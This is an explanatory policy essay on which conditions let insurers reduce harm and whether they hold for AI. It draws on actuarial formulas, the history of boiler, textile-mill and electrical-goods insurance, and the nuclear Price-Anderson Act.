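# Which conditions behind insurer-led safety governance hold for AI

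## How insurers reduce harm, and the seven conditions that help them

An insurer takes on another party's possible loss in return for a fixed payment, the premium. Insurers mostly make money by spreading losses over many customers, but since the eighteenth century some have also worked to make losses rarer. Fire insurers in Philadelphia improved the equipment of the city's firefighters and rewarded owners who built in brick, as Trout (2026) recounts in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. Later insurers inspected boilers and funded standards for electrical equipment and crash ratings for cars.

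Insurer-led safety governance means letting insurers use these private methods to do part of a safety regulator's work. Proposals to try it on AI concern both frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models, and deployers, the far more numerous businesses that build a developer's model into their own products or work. Whether the methods carry over to either group depends on what made them work in the past.

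### What an insurer sells

An insurer bases a premium on the expected loss, which is the probability of a loss times its size. If a warehouse has a 1 in 500 chance each year of a fire that would cost $400,000, its expected loss is $800 a year. The insurer adds its running costs, a profit and the cost of the capital it must hold for bad years, and might charge $1,200. The owner is willing to pay more than the fire costs on average because they can afford $1,200 a year but might not be able to absorb a sudden $400,000 loss. Large companies could often bear such losses themselves, but many buy cover anyway, partly for the engineers and claims handlers who come with it.

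The warehouse policy pays for the owner's own loss, while liability insurance pays what the policyholder owes to others it has harmed. Liability insurance matters most for AI safety because the harms in dispute fall largely on outsiders. Every policy has a limit, which is the most it will pay, and most have exclusions, which are clauses that rule out some kinds of loss.

To set a premium, insurers need to estimate the probability of a loss. In actuarial pricing, they base this estimate on records of past losses, assuming that the future will resemble them. Where past losses are few, insurers can use causal modelling, which works out how a loss would come about, such as through the physics of a hurricane crossing a coast or the spread of a disease. Causal models cost more to build, and insurers tend to pay for them only when a single event could cause them severe losses.

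### Moral hazard and the tools against it

Insurance can increase harm, because people who no longer bear the full cost of a loss have less reason to prevent it. Economists call this effect moral hazard, and it grows with the amount of cover. It is usually worse in liability insurance, which covers harm to others. Even with generous cover for her own injuries, a driver still does not want to be hurt. A factory owner with generous cover for other people's injuries lacks that personal reason to take care.

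The insurer, by contrast, has a financial reason to prevent losses. Once it has collected the premium, it keeps the money it would have paid out for any loss that does not happen, and cheap precautions let it charge less than its rivals. It may also gain from precautions that no single customer would buy. For example, a fire-resistant house helps protect the houses around it. The owner gets nothing for that, but an insurer that covers most of the street can expect fewer claims.

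*Regulation by Liability Insurance* (Baker and Swedloff, 2013) sorts what liability insurers do about risk into seven activities: pricing, choosing whom to cover, designing the contract, handling claims, providing loss-prevention services, conducting research and education, and dealing with public regulators. Risk-based premiums are the most basic tool. The insurer offers a discount for each precaution, and the customer decides whether it is worth the trouble. US car insurers have given a discount, often 20 percent, to owners who fit an anti-theft transmitter, according to an article published by the Cato Institute. With a deductible, the policyholder pays the first part of each loss and so keeps some of its incentive to prevent losses.

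Other tools depend on inspecting or monitoring customers. Pollution insurers send engineers to check how an operator has built a landfill and how it disposes of waste. Car insurers install devices that record how people drive. Jin and Vasserman found that safer drivers volunteered for this monitoring and then became 30 percent safer still (cited in Trout 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). After an inspection, an insurer can require the customer to fit sprinklers or train staff, and let the policy lapse if the customer doesn't. An insurer can also refuse to cover a customer, or refuse to pay a claim if the customer lied on the application.

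Some tools affect more than the individual customer. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that crash-tests cars and publishes safety ratings, and they lobbied for the law that made airbags compulsory.

### Does it work?

*Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) makes the best-known case that insurers can do a regulator's job, and sometimes do it better, mainly because they have better information. A government agency inspects a small sample of an industry and is not paid by results. A court sees only the evidence the two sides choose to present. An insurer collects detailed records because its prices depend on them, and it loses money or customers when those prices are wrong.

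Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied ten years later that this view mistakes damage control for regulation. Insurance creates extra losses through moral hazard, and Abraham and Schwarcz argued that insurers' precautions prevent some of these but rarely reduce harm below what it would have been without insurance. They also pointed out that an insurer that spends money making a customer safer may lose that customer to a rival with a lower premium. They found it odd to credit insurance with the good effects of deductibles, since a deductible is the part of the risk that is not insured. Trout partly agrees but answers that even a small deductible can change behaviour out of proportion to its size.

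*The Dark Side of Insurance* (Avraham and Porat, 2023) argues that insurers as a group have reason to keep risk high, since nobody would buy fire insurance if there were no fires. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) draws a pessimistic lesson for AI from cyber insurance.

Much of this dispute depends on the baseline, and Trout's framework helps here. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, though he states that the company did not fund the research. He defines the net regulatory effect as the reduction in harm minus any increase caused by moral hazard, and he tests for it in two steps.

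The test first asks whether, without insurance, something distorts how much care companies take. If every company already took the right amount, an insurer could only make things worse. But a company may be judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay for the harm it could cause and so too little reason to prevent it. It may underspend on safety research because competitors would copy the results for free. It may expect a government bailout, or its founders may be overconfident. Trout finds less room for improvement when the victims are the company's own customers, who can take their business elsewhere, than when they are strangers.

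The next step is to ask whether insurers can and will correct the distortion, which depends on the policyholder, the risk, the insurer and the insurance market. Trout finds that mutuals (insurers owned by their policyholders) have the best record, and that insurers specialising in one industry also do well. People in the trade told him that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of an insurer's attention. When he applies both steps to frontier developers, he finds large potential but doubts that the market will realise it unaided, so he proposes a narrow insurance mandate.

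The evidence Trout gathers suggests that both camps are right, but about different risks. In studies of pollution insurance, cover for small, frequent releases reduced harm slightly at best and sometimes increased it, while cover for rare disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced harm. US states made employers clearly liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, and injury rates then halved between 1926 and 1945. Trout credits workplace insurers' inspectors and safety engineers with part of that decline, but how much is hard to say because machines were also improving over those years.

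### Three formulas

Some of the limits on what an insurer can do are arithmetical. They apply to warehouses and chatbots alike.

An insurer survives on averages. Suppose it has n policies, each with losses of variance σ² (a measure of how widely they scatter), and suppose that any two policies have the same correlation ρ, which is zero when one customer's loss tells nothing about another's. The variance of the average loss is then

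σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

With no correlation, this variance is σ²/n. The spread, its square root, is σ/√n, so with 10,000 policies it is a hundredth of what it is with one. If ρ is 0.01, a correlation few people would notice in the records, the variance is about 0.0101σ² and the spread is about a tenth of σ, ten times as much as before. The 10,000 policies then reduce the spread no more than 99 independent ones would. Selling more policies does not help, because the term (1 − ρ)/n shrinks towards zero while ρ stays the same. With a million policies the spread is still a tenth of σ. The insurer has to hold more capital, charge more, or exclude whatever makes the losses move together. For deployers of AI, the obvious potential cause of correlated losses is a fault in a model that thousands of them share. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats this concentration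 on a few underlying models as the one AI problem that is clearly new to insurers.

A second formula tells an insurer how far to trust its own records. If claims arrive independently at a steady rate, the relative error of the rate it estimates from them is about

1/√(number of claims).

An estimate based on four claims has an error of about 50 percent, and one based on a hundred claims has an error of about 10 percent. Actuaries long ago decided to rely completely on a record only if the number of claims had a 90 percent chance of falling within 5 percent of its expected value. In a bell-shaped distribution, 90 percent of outcomes lie within 1.645 standard errors of the mean, so the standard is (1.645/0.05)², or about 1,082 claims. Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* gives the derivation, and Mayerson, Jones and Bowers reported that nearly the same figure,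 1,084, was in general use for car liability.

The standard counts claims, which are much scarcer than policies. If one policyholder in a hundred claims each year, collecting 1,082 claims takes about 108,000 policy-years. An insurer with fewer claims blends its own record with another estimate. Under the usual square-root rule, a record of 100 claims gets a weight of √(100/1,082), or about 30 percent. These figures cover only how often losses happen, and an insurer needs even more data when the sizes of losses vary a great deal, as they do in lawsuits.

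For disasters there may be no claims at all. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, the 95 percent upper bound on its rate is about

3/n.

A short record without a catastrophe puts only a loose upper limit on the risk. If a catastrophe has probability p in each company-year, the chance of n company-years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. If five frontier developers go ten years without a catastrophe, those 50 company-years are compatible with any yearly risk up to about 6 percent per company. For a catastrophe that would cost $10 billion, the expected loss per company is then between almost nothing and $600 million a year. Insurers can't set a useful premium from a range that wide. Lowering the upper limit to 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 company-years without a catastrophe.

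Trout thinks people overstate the problem of missing data in AI, because testers can deliberately attack a live AI system cheaply and as often as they like, which nobody can do with a power station. The formula partly supports this. Thirty thousand test runs without a failure put the failure rate below about 1 in 10,000 per run, with 95 percent confidence. But that limit applies only to failures that resemble the tests, and if a model behaves differently in real use, the tests have not covered that behavior.

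### The seven conditions

Leung and colleagues reduce Berliner's classic 1982 list of criteria for insurable risks to six: losses should be random, assessable, independent and limited in size; the premium should be affordable; and nobody should cause the loss on purpose. A risk can meet all six and still give the insurer no way to make anyone safer. To reduce harm, an insurer also needs something to observe, a remedy to demand and the power to demand it. Combining the two sets of needs gives seven conditions, each with a question to ask of any case.

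1. *Frequent observable losses.* Do enough similar losses come to light for an insurer to tell careful policyholders from careless ones? Hidden losses do not count, and old losses count for little once the technology has changed.

2. *Inspectable hazards.* Can an outsider find the danger before it does damage? Poor wiring is visible to a trained eye. With an AI system the inspector has to rely on tests, on records of its use and on what the company chooses to show.

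3. *Codified safe practice.* Is there a written set of precautions that is known to reduce the loss? "Be careful" is no use as a condition of cover. An insurer needs something that a policyholder can do and an inspector can check.

4. *Bounded and uncorrelated losses.* Could one event, through its size or the number of claims it sets off, exhaust the insurer's capital? The answer may differ sharply between a deployer's ordinary mistakes and a frontier developer's worst case.

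5. *Clear causation.* Can a court or a claims adjuster establish what caused the loss and who must pay for it? Leung and colleagues note that an AI loss may trace back to the model's output, a malicious prompt, a supplier's failure or a person who trusted the system too much, and that each account points to a different policy. The law matters here as much as the facts. Comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), which the Institute for Law & AI published, warn that insurance "likely will not work without liability". Where liability is vague, an insurer may also find it cheaper to hire lawyers than to prevent harm. Some insurers against employment claims have coached employers mainly in how not to get sued.

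6. *Accidental loss.* Does the loss come about without anybody wanting it? Precautions that stop accidents may only redirect an attacker, and the cover itself can attract one: a kidnapper who knows that the victim has ransom insurance can ask for more. Trout, who is otherwise an optimist, concedes that "Insurers will never replace the police."

7. *Insurer leverage.* Would the policyholder give up something it values if the insurer refused cover or raised the price? Most people cannot get a mortgage without home insurance, or lawfully drive without car insurance. A very large company can instead set up a captive, an insurer that it owns itself, and a judgment-proof one may not want cover in the first place.

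All seven conditions are matters of degree, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Disastrous oil spills are rare, so they fail the first condition, but the possible claim is so large that the insurer has a reason to inspect closely and model causes. Other weaknesses are harder to make up for, such as when the customer can ignore the insurer, because good inspection then helps little.

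Insurers have also created some of these conditions themselves. They pooled their loss records in shared rating bureaus, because a small company could never have gathered enough claims alone. They wrote many of the early fire prevention standards, which builders and lawmakers later adopted, and they used policy limits and exclusions to cap losses that would otherwise have been unbounded. Nearly every new technology has lacked several of the conditions at the start, so their absence is weak evidence that insurers can't reduce its harms. It matters more whether an insurer has enough money at stake to create the missing conditions, and whether the technology stays stable long enough to make that worth the cost.

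## Boilers, mill fires and electrical wiring

Writers who want insurers to help govern AI usually start with the history of fire and boiler insurance. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, cites the fire mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752 and the laboratory that fire insurers backed to test electrical goods. All three writers founded or advise the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Weil (2026), a law professor who wants compulsory liability insurance for frontier developers, adds the example of boiler inspection in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

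The insurers in these cases did most of what their admirers claim. But they often began without loss records or agreed rules, city fires bankrupted dozens of them, and some of the largest safety gains came where no insurer had inspected anything.

### Steam boilers

A boiler holds water well above its normal boiling point, and if a plate gives way, some of the water flashes into steam and tears the boiler apart. British boilers of the eighteenth century rarely worked above 10 pounds per square inch, but by the 1840s thousands ran at more than 30. Many of the people running them had little idea of the danger. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* describes bricks being placed on safety valves to raise the pressure, and a 12-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers beneath at least four floors of workers. Recorded explosions in Britain rose from 104 in the 1840s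 to 483 in the 1860s, and those in the 1860s killed 710 people.

Nobody learned much from these deaths. Until the 1880s the only official inquiry was a coroner's inquest, where jurors who knew nothing about steam almost always found the death accidental, which closed the matter. In 1869 jurors in Oxford asked for a scientific investigation, but the coroner told them he had no authority to pay for one. Henry Hiller of the National Boiler Insurance Company wanted expert witnesses at every such inquest, partly because he hoped fewer explosions would keep government inspectors away.

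Boiler inspection came before boiler insurance. After a disastrous explosion in 1854, a public meeting led to the Manchester Steam Users' Association, which inspected boilers but did not pay for losses. A rival firm added an insurance policy to the inspection in 1859, according to Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, an actuarial paper from about 1916. Americans took up the idea a few years later. In the 1850s a boiler exploded almost every four days in the United States, and most people dismissed the explosions as acts of God, according to HSB's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler*. Members of a science discussion club thought that inspection could prevent many of them. They reasoned that a policy would give owners a reason to let the inspector in and would guarantee the quality of his work. In 1866 they founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance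 Company.

In January 1871 Hartford's inspectors examined 1,030 boilers, 363 of them from the inside, and tested 106 under water pressure. They found 431 defects and considered 163 of them dangerous, according to a notice from that year reproduced in HackerNoon's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company*. By 1915 the yearly total had reached 178,992 defects, 22,077 of them dangerous. The list that Fitch took from the company's magazine includes 42,673 cases of hard scale, 15,156 of defective tubes (nearly half of them dangerous), 1,489 overloaded safety valves, and 40 boilers with no pressure gauge.

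This work took about half of all premium income. Fitch's preferred formula for the yearly premium, in dollars, separates the two things an owner was buying:

(25N + L) + (2M + 0.10NM).

N is the number of boilers, M is the cover in thousands of dollars, and L adjusts for the cost of reaching boilers in the district. The first bracket covers inspection and office costs, and the second covers losses. An owner with two boilers and $20,000 of cover, in a district where L is zero, would pay $50 for inspection and office costs and $44 for losses. A boiler policy was therefore closer to a maintenance contract with a guarantee attached. Less than half of this premium went on losses, compared with two-thirds in the warehouse example of the previous section.

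Abraham and Schwarcz object that an insurer that spends money on safety can lose customers to a cheaper rival. Hartford hardly faced that problem at first, because it had no American competitor for seventeen years. Its first American competitor, founded in 1883, soon went out of business. By the time thirteen companies were selling boiler insurance, Fitch was warning that saving any significant amount on inspections risked raising claims by much more.

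National figures make Hartford's record look less impressive. *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, published in Scientific American in March 1881, cites Hartford's records of 170 boiler explosions in the United States in 1880, which killed 259 people and injured 555. The engineering handbook *Steam* puts the number for 1887, when Hartford had been operating for two decades, at 198 and the ten-year average at about the same level. American industry was growing fast, so a flat count probably meant less risk per boiler, but the counts don't show how much less, or whether insured boilers did better than uninsured ones.

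### The factory mutuals

The record is better for the textile mills of New England. In 1822 Zachariah Allen built a mill with a fire pump, riveted hose and central heating in place of stoves, according to *Zachariah Allen (1795-1882)*. It was also one of the first to use slow-burning construction, in which heavy timbers and thick plank floors char slowly and leave few hollow spaces for fire to spread through. Allen's insurer refused his request for a lower premium. He then recruited other careful mill owners to form a mutual that would accept only well-protected factories, according to *Our history* by FM, the mutuals' modern successor. It opened in 1835, and others followed. At the end of each term, the mutuals refunded any premium left after fire losses.

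Members could also lose money, because in the early decades each signed a note promising to pay up to five times the cash premium if losses were heavy. Every owner therefore had a direct interest in how the others ran their mills. According to *The Prevention of Loss by Fire* (Atkinson, 1900), none of these mutuals had to call on the notes between 1850 and 1900. Atkinson was president of one of them, the Boston Manufacturers Mutual, and wrote partly to advertise the system, but he is frank about how crude it had been.

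The Boston company's first policies, in 1850 and 1851, covered $3.3 million of property for $33,320 in premiums, a rate of about 1 percent. By 1878 the rate before refunds had fallen only to about 0.85 percent. Until then the company had no loss tables or classes of risk. Someone visited each mill about once a year, usually just before the policy expired, and pricing depended on what two officers remembered.

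When Atkinson took over in 1878, he cancelled the policies on the worst risks and began quarterly inspections, which the mutuals later ran jointly. He then sorted the company's losses since 1850 into ten classes of mill. Losses came to more than 60 percent of premiums in one class and only 10 percent in another. He raised rates and demanded better protection where losses were heavy. But seven of the ten classes held too few mills to establish a rule, and one big fire could distort an average for years. The 1,082-claim standard is meant to measure this kind of shortage of claims. So Atkinson put much of his effort into finding out how each fire had started.

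The mill fires mostly had trivial causes. Many began with broken lanterns. Atkinson's staff examined the lanterns in use and found no safe ones, and designing a cheap safe lantern took five years. Several mill roofs burned because rats had built nests of oily rags behind the panelling, and the rags had caught fire by themselves. One fire leapt the length of a weaving room, passing over many of the looms. The oil on the machines lost 24 percent of its weight to evaporation in ten hours at a temperature that a hot bearing could easily reach. Atkinson told the oil makers that he would warn his members against them by name. They threatened to sue, he invited them to, and within a year he couldn't find a sample of the old oil to experiment on. Some members told him that they saved more on oil over the next two years than they spent on insurance.

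Sprinklers met more resistance. Two of Atkinson's fellow insurers opposed them outright, but he decided to make them a condition of cover "cost what it might". Half the mills had sprinklers within ten years and practically all within twenty.

Low losses at the mutuals do not by themselves prove that insurance made mills safer, since an insurer that admits only careful owners will have few fires anyway. The paper mills are better evidence. Their losses had been far above average, and instead of dropping them, the mutuals raised the mills' rates and pressed for new designs. Over the following decade the Boston company had no paper-mill loss above $5,000. These were largely the same owners in the same trade, so selection explains less of the change. Atkinson was also lucky in his members, as he knew of no owner in fifty years who had burned a mill for the insurance money.

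### City fires

Atkinson would not offer mutual cover in crowded city districts, because an owner there might have a dangerous neighbour he could not control. Such a neighbour also makes the insurer's losses correlated, since fire can spread from one building to the next. Baranoff's history of American fire insurance gives the toll of such fires.

| Fire | Insurers that failed | Share of insured losses paid |
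|---|---|---|
| New York, 1835 | 23 of 26 local companies | – |
| Chicago, 1871 | 68 of about 200 | about 40 percent |
| Boston, 1872 | 32 more | about 70 percent |
| Baltimore, 1904 | a few Maryland companies | 90 percent |
| San Francisco, 1906 | 20 suspended business, some only for a time | about 90 percent |

San Francisco's fire destroyed far more than Chicago's, and insurers paid out $225 million, yet most of them survived because they had spread their risk. Safer buildings had little to do with it. After 1835, companies began to sell in many cities at once. By the 1880s they rarely insured more than $10,000 in a single city block, and twenty or more might share the cover on one large building.

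Insurers also stopped undercutting each other. Competition had pushed premiums down until they covered only the losses of ordinary years, leaving nothing for the great fire that might come once or twice in a generation. The National Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of insurers founded in 1866, twice failed to fix prices nationally. It then left pricing to local boards of insurance agents and turned to fire prevention and statistics. The local boards were cartels that kept prices high enough to build reserves. They also pooled loss data, inspected buildings and charged extra for faults such as missing fire doors. Many customers hated them. By 1906 nineteen states had banned such price-fixing, and insurers got around the bans by setting up private bureaus that issued "advisory" rates.

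Fire insurers lowered ρ in the first formula of the previous section by selling policies in many cities, because a fire in Chicago does not spread to Boston. Insurers of AI deployers can't do the same, because a fault in a shared model can affect deployers wherever they are.

### Electrical goods

Electricity introduced a new cause of fire to these cities. For the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, builders ran miles of untried wiring through halls of plaster and jute, and the insurers considered refusing cover. Their threat led the fair's director to strengthen its fire brigade, water supply and inspections, according to UL's *Engineering Progress* (2016), an authorised history. The insurers also brought in William Merrill, a young electrical inspector from Boston, and agreed to insure the fair partly because of his work.

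Merrill's employers in Boston had already refused to pay for a testing laboratory, but in 1894 insurers and some equipment makers in Chicago backed him. He started the laboratory, which later became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), above a fire station with $350 of equipment, according to UL's *129 Years*. In 1895 his staff ran 75 tests on a budget of $3,000. Manufacturers sent in samples, which the engineers burned, corroded, dropped or blew up, depending on the product. Around 1916 a test took a month on average, and about half of the products passed. From 1906 UL also sold labels for goods that met its standards, and its inspectors visited the factories to check that later batches matched the sample.

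Installation also needed rules. By the end of the 1890s the country had more than five competing electrical standards, according to the trade site PASS National, and a joint conference followed. The National Fire Protection Association, founded in 1896, wrote model codes, which are rules a private body drafts for others to adopt, and included UL's test results in them. Under a 1914 agreement, UL alone judged whether a device was suitable, and the two bodies worked with the National Board on installation rules. Lessons from a mill fire could then reach a city code. An iron fire door had once warped and let a fire into one of the mutuals' mills, and some mills had switched to wooden doors clad in tin. UL's first published standard, in 1903, was for tin-clad fire doors.

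Weil argues that UL earned its authority in the decades when it answered to insurers, who paid when it was wrong. He contrasts this with plans to let frontier developers choose and pay their own auditors. UL's history only partly fits that contrast. Its charter, from the early 1900s, already provided for contracts with manufacturers. By about 1916, a year before UL separated its finances from the National Board, manufacturers were paying for tests whether or not their products passed. Merrill complained that press notices exaggerated how much the insurers gave. UL's output of labels grew from 50 million a year in 1915 to 50 million a month in 1923, mostly after the separation. Insurers may have mattered more as readers of UL's reports than as a source of its money. They used the reports and the label to judge risks, so UL would have lost its most important audience if it had tested carelessly.

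UL's first test report, in March 1894, was on asbestos paper. Merrill found that it did not burn but was useless as an electrical insulator. UL and the fire insurers then helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools. It slowed fires there, but decades later it turned out to have killed people who breathed in its dust. Lung disease did not appear in the claims of the fire insurers, who were looking for fires.

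### Which conditions the insurers found and which they made

Set against the seven conditions, the three cases started from different places.

| Condition | Boilers | Mill fires | Electrical goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent observable losses | Present; Hartford kept the national count | Present, but the Boston mutual had no tables until 1879 | Present; UL collected accident reports |
| Inspectable hazards | Present for a trained eye; Hartford supplied the inspectors | Present; the mutuals made visits regular | Partly hidden; UL built the tests |
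| Codified safe practice | Absent; Hartford wrote specifications | Mostly absent; the mutuals wrote rules on sprinklers, hose and oil | Conflicting; insurers helped to unify the rules |
| Bounded and uncorrelated losses | Present | Present, because most mills stood apart | Absent in cities until insurers spread their cover |
| Clear causation | Weak; inquests rarely found the cause | Weak; the mutuals traced it fire by fire | Weak; laboratory tests helped |
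| Accidental loss | Present | Present | Present |
| Insurer leverage | Weak, since owners could go without cover | Strong over members, none over others | Strong at the World's Fair; later the label helped |

Boilers came closest to satisfying the fourth condition from the start. The worst explosion that Fitch lists, at Brockton, Massachusetts, in 1905, killed 58 people and destroyed about $250,000 of property. The insurance industry could absorb a loss of that size. One boiler explosion could set off others in the same building (36 exploded together at Shamokin, Pennsylvania, in 1894), but not in another city.

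Insurers did most to create records, inspectors, written rules and knowledge of causes, but the mutuals took 43 years to establish regular inspections and two more decades to finish fitting sprinklers. They could work this slowly because a cotton mill of 1880 still resembled one of 1850. Frontier developers replace their models within months. Weil answers that an insurer can write one-year policies on the developer as a whole and adjust the premium whenever its work changes. That would deal with pricing, but it would give the insurer no extra time to discover causes of loss in AI comparable to the rats' nests.

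The three cases also differ from proposals for frontier AI in whose losses the insurance covered. The mutuals, the fire companies and, in its early years, Hartford mainly paid for damage to their customers' own property, so an owner who let the inspector in was protecting his own mill. A frontier developer buying liability cover would mostly be paying to cover harm to strangers, where moral hazard tends to be worse. City fire insurers came closer to covering harm to strangers, since a fire in one building could spread to the next. But they often insured the next building too, and paid for the damage whether or not a court blamed anyone.

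### How much credit insurers deserve

American boilers became much safer before the country had a boiler insurer. In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) calculated yearly explosion rates for steamboats on the western rivers, based on the distance passengers and crew travelled. These rates average about 44 explosions per billion person-miles in 1825–29 and about 8 in 1848–52. After Congress passed a strict safety law in 1852, the rate fell again, to an average of about 2 in 1853–60. A weaker law passed in 1838 had no comparable effect.

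To explain the long decline before 1852, Langlois and colleagues point to better gauges, wrought-iron boiler ends, pumps that kept feeding the boiler while the boat stood at a dock, and boats with fewer owners, who had more reason to watch the crew. They also credit research that the government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to do in the 1830s. The institute blew up boilers in a quarry and disproved a popular theory that water inside a boiler turned into explosive hydrogen. Langlois and colleagues suspect that this research saved more lives than the regulations did.

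Railway locomotives are a second comparison, because railways mostly left their boilers uninsured. Fitch called the accident record of these boilers excessively heavy. The Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal regulator, then required companies to get its approval for how they designed, built and inspected them. Writing a few years later, Fitch saw noticeably fewer explosions in the figures for the latest year or two. The record is short, but it suggests that competent inspection matters more for boiler safety than insurance does.

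Fire prevention had a mixed record too. According to UL (2019), the country's fire losses dismayed members of the National Board in 1922, after decades of testing and code-writing. Big city fires eventually stopped, which Baranoff attributes to better construction and firefighting. Insurers contributed to both, but so did architects, city governments and taxpayers.

Boiler deaths have fallen greatly since 1880, when 259 people died. Bulk Transporter's *Boiler, Pressure Vessel Accidents Post Increase* reports that accidents with boilers and other pressure vessels killed 14 people in the United States in 2000. Over those 120 years, steelmakers improved their plate, old designs disappeared, electric motors replaced factory steam engines, and states passed inspection laws. Comparing the totals can't show how many lives each change saved.

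Law and insurance are especially hard to separate because they came to depend on each other. Massachusetts tightened its boiler law after explosions in 1905 and 1906, while Washington had no state boiler law until 1951, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Celebrate the 75th Anniversary of Boiler Law in Washington*. Many such laws let insurers' inspectors carry out the inspections. By 2005 insurers carried out about 80 percent of registered boiler inspections in the country, and their trade association was lobbying for laws in states that still had none, Claims Journal (2005) reported. The association argued, among other things, that a state can shut down a dangerous boiler, while an insurer can only cancel the policy.

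Insurers probably supplied most of the inspectors, while the law supplied much of the pressure on owners to let them in. Missouri law requires regular boiler inspection by the state or an insurer, but St. Louis kept an exemption. In April 2017 a boiler the size of a van blew out of a box factory there and landed on a neighbouring business. The explosion killed three people that week, according to Claims Journal's *Experts Question Missouri City’s Boiler Standards After Blast* (2017), and a fourth victim died later. A single explosion proves little about a law, but insurers had been free to inspect boilers in St. Louis for a century and a half, and the state had never required owners there to admit them.

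## Nuclear power: few plants and very large possible losses

Boiler and fire insurers learned from thousands of losses, but insurers of American nuclear reactors have paid for only one serious accident since they began covering the plants in the late 1950s. They have still made money, and they employ nuclear engineers who inspect the plants. Some people who want insurers to help govern frontier AI developers cite this precedent, because the worst AI losses would also be rare and very large.

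However, nuclear insurance depended heavily on law. Congress capped liability for accidents, decided whose policy would pay, and made insurance a condition of running a reactor.

### How Congress made reactors insurable

Until 1954 federal law kept private companies from holding large amounts of reactor fuel. When Congress lifted the restriction, power companies could not find enough liability insurance. A major accident seemed unlikely, but the claims from one could have used up all the available cover, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (2021), a report for the federal regulator by Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues. Insurers had no past accidents to price from, and they had never offered any other American industry more than $15 million of cover. In 1956 a group of them formed a pool, in which each member takes a share of every policy, and raised $60 million. Power companies and equipment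 makers told Congress that they would probably stay out of the business unless the law limited their liability.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set that limit at $560 million per accident, or about $5 billion in 2019 prices. The pool would pay the first $60 million and the federal government the next $500 million. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with a promise of payment from the operators. If an accident costs more than the first policy covers, every operator must now pay part of the excess for each large reactor it owns, wherever the accident happened. By 1982 there were enough reactors for these promises to replace the government's share entirely.

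| Who pays | 1957 | 1982 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers of the plant | $60 million | $160 million | $500 million |
| All operators together | – | $400 million | $15.8 billion |
| Federal government | $500 million | – | – |
| Limit per accident | $560 million | $560 million | $16.3 billion |

The 2025 figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The operators' layer is based on 95 reactors at $165.9 million each, including a 5 percent surcharge. Operators would owe this money only after an accident, and no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so victims might wait more than six years for all of it.

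If damage exceeds the limit, Congress decides whether to pay the rest, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. Liability for a similar accident at three American reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion. Critics call the cap a subsidy because operators do not have to insure against the worst accidents. The cap limits the insurer's loss, as the fourth condition requires, but leaves victims or taxpayers to bear the rest. It also gives operators less reason to prevent an accident that would cost more than the limit.

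### One company to sue

A reactor accident could be the fault of the operator, the designer, a pump maker or a maintenance contractor. The operator's policy covers all of them, so an injured neighbour can claim against the operator. After a severe release, the operator must give up most of its legal defences. The neighbour still has to prove that the radiation caused the injury and how much the injury cost, but not that anyone was careless.

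Insurers wanted this arrangement as much as victims did. Without it, every supplier would have needed its own policy. Insurers would have had to divide their limited capital among those policies, and one accident could have triggered claims on many of them. Ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, which leaves nearly all the insurers' exposure in one place. An insurer therefore knows which plant to inspect and has a large sum at stake there.

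### Setting a premium without loss records

The pool is now called American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) and is the only seller of the first layer of cover. From 1957 to 2018 it received claims over 243 alleged incidents and paid about $522 million, including legal costs. The 243 incidents are far short of the 1,082 claims that actuaries want before they rely on a record. Most of the claims also concerned workers' exposure or routine releases, so an insurer can learn little from them about meltdowns. According to Arceneaux and colleagues, who drew heavily on ANI's own account, "actuarial assessments are not possible", so the insurers use judgment.

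ANI bases the premium first on the reactor's type, power and containment, and on the people and property around it. Power and location usually affect the premium most, although neither depends on how carefully the operator runs the plant. ANI then adjusts for the plant's record. Nuclear engineers on its permanent staff inspect the plant, and their inspections produce an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge.

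The sums are small for the owner of a reactor. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, a summary by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors. If ANI raised that premium by a fifth, the operator would pay an extra $220,000 a year. ANI also puts about three-quarters of each premium in a reserve, holds it for ten years and refunds what claims across the industry have not used, so an accident at one plant would shrink every operator's refund. By 2018 it had returned $782 million, or about 62 percent of the reserve premiums paid up to 2008.

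Engineers can estimate the risk of a meltdown without seeing many. They start with a mishap, such as a broken cooling pipe, trace what happens if each safety system then works or fails, and multiply the probabilities along each path. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, the emergency pumps then fail one time in 100, and the containment building leaks one time in 10. A radioactive release by this path would happen once in a million reactor-years. Engineers add up the results for all such paths to get the total risk. They need data only on parts such as pipes and pumps, which fail often enough for their failure rates to be measured.

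Multiplying the systems' failure probabilities is not valid when one cause, such as an earthquake or flood, can disable several of them. The NRC has paid more attention to such causes since a tsunami struck the Fukushima reactors. It now has its own risk models for every operating American reactor. In earlier studies, the estimates for different plants varied by several orders of magnitude, partly because the analysts used different methods.

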